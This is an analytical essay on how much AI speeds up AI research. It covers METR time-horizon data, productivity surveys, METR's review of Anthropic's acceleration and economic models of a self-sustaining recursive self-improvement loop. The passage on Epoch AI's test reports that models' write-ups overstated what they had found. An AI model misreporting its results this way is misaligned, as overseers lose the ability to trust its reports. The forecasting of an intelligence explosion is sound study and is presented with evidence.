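How fast the horizon appears to grow depends on the success rate chosen. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's figures for the two ranges of task length puts the 50% horizon at roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The same fit puts the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. The 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data and deserve little weight on their own, but they are consistent with Naam's view that reliability on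 short tasks is improving slowly. Agents have become much better at long tasks but still fail a persistent share of easier ones.

OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Success rates would understate the gain in ability if staff now hand over harder work, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks agents handle well. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania takes Naam's comparison as a reason to distrust forecasts that extrapolate benchmarks to very short timelines. The comparison is a good reason to distrust the task lengths in those forecasts, but a weaker reason to distrust the pace, because a constant 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or a delay of about 18 months at METR's latest rate. The delay would be much longer if the 80% horizon in real use keeps growing as slowly as it did in 2026.

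### Open-ended and freelance work

METR's November update also included research tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. They still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish, partly because an expert has to judge each result.

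AI agents are also unreliable at everyday errands. ShellBench, a benchmark based on more than ten million real interactions with agents, gives them personal tasks amid emails, calendars, outdated information and phishing attempts. Most of these tasks would take a person far less than a week. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded in all three attempts on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time.

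The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to testing whether an agent can replace a paid worker. Agents receive real freelance projects, and the score is the share for which evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. Because people assess the finished work, the index avoids much of the problem with automatic scoring.

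The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This rise is strong evidence that rapid progress extends beyond tasks a computer can mark. The scores also confirm that METR's horizon is far from a general measure of working ability, since GPT-6 Astra can complete week-long software tasks about half the time but matched professionals on only about a fifth of these projects. Freelancers usually work from a written brief, so even a much higher score would not show how well agents can do jobs that depend on years of experience inside one organisation.

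## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Agents that finish longer tasks speed up AI research only to the extent that those tasks were holding it back. People often confuse three quantities when they describe this effect. The speed-up on a task is the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A worker's output is the value of everything that person delivers in, say, a month. The pace of a company's research programme is how fast its models improve. AI can make one task ten times faster, raise the worker's output by much less, and barely change the pace of the programme.

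### Why large speed-ups shrink

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the total gain when only part of the work gets faster. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged,

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster. Coding now takes two hours and everything else still takes 20, so the researcher finishes the same work in 22 hours, about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the work would only go twice as fast.

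| Share of work that AI speeds up | Threefold speed-up | Tenfold speed-up | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |

The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, they do more of whatever AI has made faster, and some of that extra work is worth little. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken weeks by hand but adds little value to the project.

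A research programme also needs compute. Researchers who work twice as fast but share the same chips will spend more time waiting for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a rough formula for this:

pace of AI research = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimates that research would go about 2.1 times as fast if AI help were worth as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast and compute stayed the same. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs, which AI help doesn't affect. Overall progress would therefore be only about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling its pace would require employees to work 5.3 times as fast.

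The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, and with these values the same fourfold speed-up of staff would make overall progress 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast. Still, the formula shows how a company's employees could honestly report enormous gains while its models improved only somewhat faster.

### Randomised trials

The cleanest way to measure a speed-up is to randomly allow AI on some tasks and forbid it on others. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

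The slowdown finding is now out of date. It concerns models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Kwa (2026) attributes part of the result to developers' inexperience with AI. The gap of 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what was measured is still relevant, because most later evidence relies on people's own estimates.

METR tried to run another randomised trial in late 2025. Kwa, who works at METR, writes that this was impossible because AI had become so useful that developers were reluctant to work without it. Their reluctance suggests that AI helps them. But a trial limited to tasks that developers will still do without AI would underestimate the gain, because it would leave out the tasks where AI helps most. No comparable trial has measured the effect of the agents that AI companies use today.

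### What researchers report about themselves

When companies don't have trial results, they ask their staff how much AI helps. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

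METR considered these answers very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's reasons were that employees put little effort into their answers and that one person's gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Amdahl's law gives another reason for doubt. A worker's total output can rise 12-fold only if AI speeds up at least 92% of the work, and at 92% the sped-up work would have to take almost no time. Thinking, meetings and waiting for experiments surely take more than 8% of a researcher's week. The employees were probably comparing how long their current tasks take with and without AI, including many tasks they would never have done without it.

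METR tried to avoid this problem by asking about value as well as speed when it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. The median answer was threefold for speed and between 1.4- and twofold for value, depending on how METR worded the value question. METR's employees, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

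This survey has weaknesses too. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

Asking about trade-offs may produce more careful answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) surveyed 101 research staff on what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its compute. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, agents are equivalent to having about 1.7 times as many staff. Greenblatt points out that adding staff helps much less than speeding up existing staff by the same factor, so the equivalent speed-up per worker is less than 1.7 times.

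These answers are rough because they concern hypothetical losses, but they are close to outside estimates and very far from 12. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research gives Greenblatt's best guess as about 1.55-fold for all staff work and 1.75-fold for research engineering. *My picture of the present in AI*, written slightly earlier, estimated that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast by the time of writing.

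### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa tried to work out what this implies about their total output. The simplest model treats research output as a product of code and other work:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If it was half and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code raises output by the square root of 8, or 2.8-fold.

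The model could be wrong about how well extra code makes up for a lack of other work. But Kwa got nearly the same answer with a more general formula, whose elasticity σ is low when each kind of work is nearly useless without the other and high when one can easily replace the other.

| Elasticity σ | Coding speed-up that would explain the data | Time now spent coding | Gain in researcher's output |
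|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

The answers are similar because researchers decide how to spend their time. If extra code were of little use without other work, they would spend fewer hours coding, so only a huge speed-up in coding could explain eight times as much code. That speed-up would free many hours for their other work. If extra code were very useful, they would code nearly all day, so a modest speed-up would explain the same increase.

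If other work were a strict bottleneck, sensible researchers would never write more than twice as much code, because they couldn't use the rest. The eightfold increase therefore means either that extra code can partly substitute for other work, or that much of the extra code has little value.

The share of time once spent coding affects the gain more than σ does. In the simple model, the gain is 1.9-fold if that share is 30% and 4.3-fold if it is 70%.

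AI also tends to use more lines of code for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by the central figure of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. Kwa also adjusts for AI speeding up careful, high-stakes code less than routine code, which reduces the gain in output to between 1.8- and 2.1-fold. Output rose from 2.5 to 5.8 to 8 times its old level in successive quarters, and AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the recent growth.

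Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents raise the output of Anthropic's researchers about 2.5-fold, though others at METR disagree. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that researchers divide their time sensibly. Evidence from ordinary software development suggests caution. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) discusses data in which AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but software releases by far less.

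Epoch AI tried to measure engineers' output more directly in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced developer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor's changes would have taken more than 24 hours. This is better than counting lines of code, but it still measures the effort AI saves rather than the value of the result.

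### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, provides direct evidence on a whole research programme. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, histories of algorithmic efficiency, training compute in many areas, headcount, code output and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

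METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR's access was also limited. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

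The 1.9-fold acceleration described earlier (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) was measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It means that the company made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. METR judges more broadly that the company improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3-fold or 3-fold.

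METR, which had the company's training compute figures, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not make the line steeper. Steady growth would not have made it steeper either, so the remaining explanation is better methods and data, whether people or AI found them.

METR also looked for limits on algorithmic improvement, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant one, but it was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of these limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Whether the acceleration can sustain itself is a separate question, and one year of data from one company can't do much to settle it.

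The evidence Anthropic redacted includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. thezvi notes that the full report ran to about 100 pages. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, and says that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

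Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI speeds up AI research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's August risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the models of mid-July may plausibly already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

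### Doubts about the doubling

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would raise the ratio of the recent growth rate to the earlier one. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times an earlier rate of 15 but only 1.45 times a rate of 20. The ratio is lower, at 1.4, when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

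The shape of the change is also uncertain. A commenter in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. A jump could come from one especially large or well-trained model, without any lasting change in how research is done. METR's evidence suggests that a jump alone doesn't explain the change, but a jump may still account for some of the 1.9 figure.

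The index may exaggerate progress in wider ability because it consists of tasks that a computer can check. But METR also lists reasons its figure might be too low: some growth rates have recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

OpenAI's data show a much smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that progress on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the industry since late 2024. The two companies use different versions of the index, and OpenAI's figure is an average over more than a year, so a recent acceleration would barely affect it.

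OpenAI's use of agents has grown much faster than its models have improved. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in October each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher's agents used about $2,400 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration*, says the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though the company's compute had also grown substantially. It warns that progress probably won't keep pace with these measures because the work agents do worst will take up more of researchers' time, an example of Amdahl's law.

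Anthropic's progress on checkable tasks has probably sped up, because METR saw far more evidence than it could publish and didn't base its conclusion on the public graph alone. The doubling is less certain, because nobody outside the company can check it and no other developer has shown a change of that size.

### How much of the acceleration to credit to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR arrived at its guess partly by elimination, since training compute did not grow faster, while the use of AI grew enormously and staff described large benefits.

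Greenblatt's formula allows a rough check. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7. If compute for experiments stayed on its old trend, Anthropic's staff would need to work nearly four times as fast as in the earlier period to reach that pace. Kwa's central estimate for the second quarter was only 2.5 times. Newer models and help with tasks other than coding might explain the difference, but so might extra compute for experiments. If staff worked 2.5 times as fast, experiment compute two thirds above its old trend would be enough.

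Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably increased its R&D compute as AI made its researchers faster. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so a company gains by giving them proportionally more chips. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since a company can keep its main training runs on trend while spending more on experiments. If labour and compute increased together, labour would account for 55% of the combined effect under Greenblatt's exponents. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. Tadepalli adds that the conclusion doesn't depend on this formula.

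AI arguably deserves credit for the extra compute too, if the company bought it only because AI had made compute more useful. How that credit is assigned mostly doesn't change explanations of past progress, but it matters more for forecasts, because better AI models can keep raising researchers' output while chip production eventually limits compute for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, a slowdown in compute around 2029 would remove more of the acceleration than you would expect from METR's 80% estimate.

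### What agents achieve alone

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mostly as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". According to Infobae's account of OpenAI's report, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. The company counts Claude as leading a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured tasks ran entirely without people.

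Tests of agents working alone mostly fit this picture. In its trial of the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, METR (2026) gave each agent continuous access to four powerful computers. Even for the best models, METR judged only about 70% of the changes good enough for the contest's maintainers to accept. According to METR, the agents make the easy gains cheaply and then stall, so running an agent twice doesn't double the improvement. METR concludes that agents working alone don't dramatically change the pace of progress on this contest, though people working with agents might.

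Epoch AI set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

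Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions whose answers the original researchers had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions and one training method are a small sample, and models have improved since July. Still, these failures fit METR's November finding that its researchers considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. In each case the agents could carry out the work but made poor choices about what to do or misjudged how well it had gone.

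OpenAI's records show a similar division of labour. Between August and October, its agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 43% of tasks building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar. According to the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote.

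In the November report, researchers also described where the main ideas behind recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited every core idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, as Infobae reports. One said Codex had found key insights, and another said the main idea came from a person but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Several said agents lack research taste, though one had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last.

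## Whether automated research can sustain its own acceleration

AI that speeds up AI research creates a feedback loop, because better methods produce more capable AI, which helps find further methods. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. METR (2026) notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI's capability to its own improvement, and others only for strong feedback. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the supply of chips, human researchers and other outside inputs stays fixed. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because progress could still slow as ideas became harder to find,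 even with AI doing all the research. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

### A model of the loop

Economists often describe technological progress with a formula that also suits AI research:

S′ = R × S^(1−b)

S is algorithmic efficiency, S′ is the speed at which it rises, and R is research output. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and is unrelated to the b in the scaling law. Dividing both sides of the equation by S gives the growth rate of efficiency, R/S^b. If efficiency doubles, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate requires research output to rise 1.41-fold (2^0.5) when b is 0.5, and to double when b is 1.

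Research output depends on labour, L, and experiment compute, E:

R = L^a × E^(1−a)

Greenblatt's rough formula has this form, with a at 0.55. While people do the research, labour grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all of it, a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run about twice as many AI researchers, so labour grows in proportion to S. With compute fixed,

growth rate = constant × S^(a−b)

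Growth therefore accelerates when a is greater than b, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling always takes four months.

| a | b | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 2.1 months | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 14 months | 81 months |

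In the top row, the doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, so efficiency would become infinite after 60 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that this can't happen unless the time each trip round the loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Training runs and experiments take time, so that probably wouldn't happen in practice. Efficiency could still grow faster than exponentially. If every generation of AI took three months, and successive generations multiplied efficiency by two, three, four and so on, efficiency would outgrow any exponential without becoming infinite.

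A loop that fails the condition can still produce a large burst of progress. If automation suddenly multiplies the research workforce by 100 and a is 0.3, progress becomes four times as fast (100^0.3). If b is 0.5, the pace then declines, reaching its old level only after efficiency has risen 1,000-fold. If efficiency used to double every eight months, that rise would take about three and a half years, roughly half as long as at the old pace. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also predicts that automation will make progress much faster at first, and treats further acceleration as a separate question.

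Forecasters can estimate b from the past. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, then

b = growth rate of research effort / growth rate of efficiency

with both rates on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has roughly tripled each year, based on growth in staff and chips. If efficiency also tripled, b is 1. If efficiency rose tenfold, as Epoch AI guessed in February 2026, b is 0.48. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, each doubling would take 1.37 times as long as the last in the first case and 0.95 times as long in the second. The uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency is therefore large enough to decide whether this simple loop accelerates or fades.

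### Experiment compute as a limit

The formula assumes that *a* stays the same however many AI researchers share the same chips. But a million researchers with enough compute for a thousand experiments may contribute little more than a hundred thousand would. The difference depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder about the results they have, and complements if researchers can learn little more without running another experiment.

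Economists describe both possibilities with a constant-elasticity production function:

R = (w × L^ρ + (1−w) × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here w is the weight on labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 1, the function becomes the simpler formula above. The table shows what happens to research output if w is 0.5 and compute stays fixed.

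| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour | Effective value of a at 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30-fold | 250,000-fold | 0.91 |
| 1 | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.98-fold | 2.00-fold | 0.01 |

In the bottom row, no amount of labour can more than double output. As labour becomes abundant, a falls towards zero, so it eventually drops below any positive b and the acceleration ends. When σ is 2, a rises towards 1 and the loop gets stronger.

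Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used two models to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. They found that compute and labour are substitutes in the baseline model but complements in the "frontier experiments" model. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether researchers need larger experiments as the main training runs grow.

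Estimates of σ come from how companies respond to changes in relative prices. In an invented example, compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies respond by using 100 times as much compute per researcher, which implies a σ of 2. But if the largest training runs have also grown 200-fold, and experiments must grow with them to be useful, each useful experiment now costs 20 times as much relative to pay, and each researcher can run half as many. The same history then implies a σ of about 0.2.

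How much a lack of compute slows research probably varies with the kind of research. Small refinements often work equally well in small and large models, so researchers can test them on small ones. Methods whose advantage grows with scale, such as the transformer, need larger experiments. Past data can't show what would happen if labour suddenly grew a thousand times faster than compute, because no company has experienced that.

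AI companies could measure how much their progress depends on researchers and on compute by randomly giving some teams more staff and others more compute. Cunningham and colleagues also propose a cheaper survey, which would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A shortage of training compute could also weaken the feedback loop from AI progress to faster AI research, if new methods help only in larger training runs. But researchers who expected such a shortage might look for methods that work well in small runs, which they have had little reason to do so far.

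### How strong the loop is now

The model above counts only the number of AI researchers, although newer models are also better researchers. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) by following the loop through capability, measured on the ECI:

loop strength = (1/b) × (research gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from efficiency)

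The acceleration sustains itself if the strength is above 1. They set 1/b at 1 and estimate from Epoch AI's data on training compute that multiplying efficiency by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 ECI points. They found almost no direct evidence for the middle term, the increase in research effort from each ECI point, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the strength to reach 1. The threshold is 1/6.5, or 0.154 on a logarithmic scale, which they describe as 15% more research effort per point. Anthropic would meet this condition if replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, made its research 15% more productive.

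Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with what companies report. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9% per point, compounded, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

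Even 0.56 is probably too high, because they consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and faster staff raise research output by less when experiments also need compute. The table applies their calculation to two other estimates from the previous section. The last column uses Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour.

| Gain in staff output | Loop strength if only labour matters | Loop strength if compute matters too |
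|---|---|---|
| 4-fold, reported by Anthropic's staff | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 2.5-fold, estimated by Kwa | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 1.55-fold, estimated by Greenblatt | 0.18 | 0.10 |

All of these figures depend on b. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, 1/b rises to 2.1, and the fourfold gain with labour alone produces a self-sustaining loop. But tenfold growth is hard to reconcile with the ECI. The index rises 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e, so its recent trend of 14 points a year implies that effective compute grows only 8.6-fold a year. Efficiency could then grow tenfold only if training compute were shrinking.

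Research effort may also have grown faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If effort has grown much faster than efficiency, each unit of effort is producing less, and the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is weaker.

A more basic weakness is that the calculation averages over all 16 points, although the latest models have probably raised output more per point than earlier ones. If output rose 2.5-fold and half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, came in the last five points, those points added about 9% each, compared with an average of 6%. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much the next model will raise output.

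### Partial and indirect loops

AI may accelerate only part of the work. If a training run consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI gradually reduces the cost of one to zero, the whole run still costs half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making software run faster, and less with new architectures. Capability could likewise accelerate in mathematics and programming long before it does in work that is hard to check.

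In practice, the supply of chips and data also grows, because more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more of both. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* analyses this economic loop together with the technological one, and finds that growth becomes explosive if their combined strength is great enough. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the two strengths are added together, so a technological loop with a strength of 0.56 would need 0.44 from the economic loop to reach the threshold of 1.

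They didn't estimate the economic loop, which they expect to work more slowly, but it may already matter. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes the views of some critics of METR's report on Anthropic, who think the company's progress comes from its spending on compute, which is growing even faster. This partly fits Tadepalli's argument that extra compute for experiments explains much of the acceleration.

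### Whether better research taste can overcome the limit

AI could make limited compute less of a constraint by choosing better experiments. A researcher who learns as much from one experiment as a rival learns from two has, in effect, twice the compute. The AI Futures Project expects this skill, called research taste, to drive most of any software intelligence explosion, because further gains in coding matter less once compute for experiments is scarce. Its fastest scenarios involve a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last purely because taste improves.

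Until recently, forecasters had to guess how fast that happens. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of it: how well a model designs experiments and learns from their results when someone else has chosen the problem. The benchmark has eight unpublished tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The tested model describes each experiment, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result, so coding ability doesn't affect the comparison much.

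They recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed / compute the model needed

to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

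Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

The quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Both trends can be true because the last improvements on a task take the most compute, so a model that finishes slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's score many hours earlier. Opus 5.5 matched the experts with less than half their compute, but its final results were only 14% better. The compute multiplier can be used directly in models of the loop, but the slower trend may be a better guide to whether AI can keep finding results that people haven't reached.

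Real research also rarely has such a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The older and newer models lost similar proportions, so the test gives no reason to expect slower improvement on messier work.

None of the 540 official AI submissions that were classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did the human experts' submissions. These tasks may therefore not require invention, and progress could still slow where invention is needed.

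#### The threshold for a self-sustaining loop

Jaffe and Sherburn also added taste to Cunningham and colleagues' model. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, which raises effective experiment compute by 0.151 a point on a logarithmic scale. Better models are also better researchers in other ways. The return to researcher quality, γ, measures how much one ECI point adds to the effective number of AI researchers. If γ is 0.21, one more point is worth about 23% more copies of the same model. In a fully automated company, the condition becomes

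γ × (share of spending on AI researchers) + 0.151 × (share on experiments) > 0.154

If the company divides its spending equally, γ has to exceed about 0.16. Jaffe and Sherburn give a threshold of about 0.21, which is enough for almost any split. By this formula, it would be enough even if only 5% of spending went to AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. Most of that range is above both thresholds, but the estimate combines two older studies of different tasks and models.

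The result changes if people still do part of the work. Human researchers don't improve with each new model, so money spent on them adds nothing to the left side of the condition. If they receive a third of research spending, only values in the upper half of the range for γ can satisfy the condition, and none can once experiments take more than about 30%. Companies today are closer to this case. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and another that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

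The margin between 0.151 and 0.154 is also very thin. The interval for ECI points per doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8. At 8.8, a company that divided its spending equally would need γ above 0.23, while at 3.1 the loop would sustain itself across nearly the whole range. The calculation further assumes that taste improves as fast in large-scale research as in single-chip tasks, and that γ doesn't already include it.

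Taste has a similarly large effect in the AI Futures Project's model. Replacing Kokotajlo's assumption of about eight ECI points per doubling with 4.6 raises the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that the ability to choose problems, which they didn't measure, improves as quickly as what they did measure.

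### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In September 2026, Naam argued that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help, but doubts that this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

Part of the argument is that agents still can't do research alone, as the OpenAI and Anthropic records described earlier show. This is good evidence that full automation has not arrived, but weak evidence about what would happen if it did, because an agent that could finish month-long projects might or might not face steep diminishing returns.

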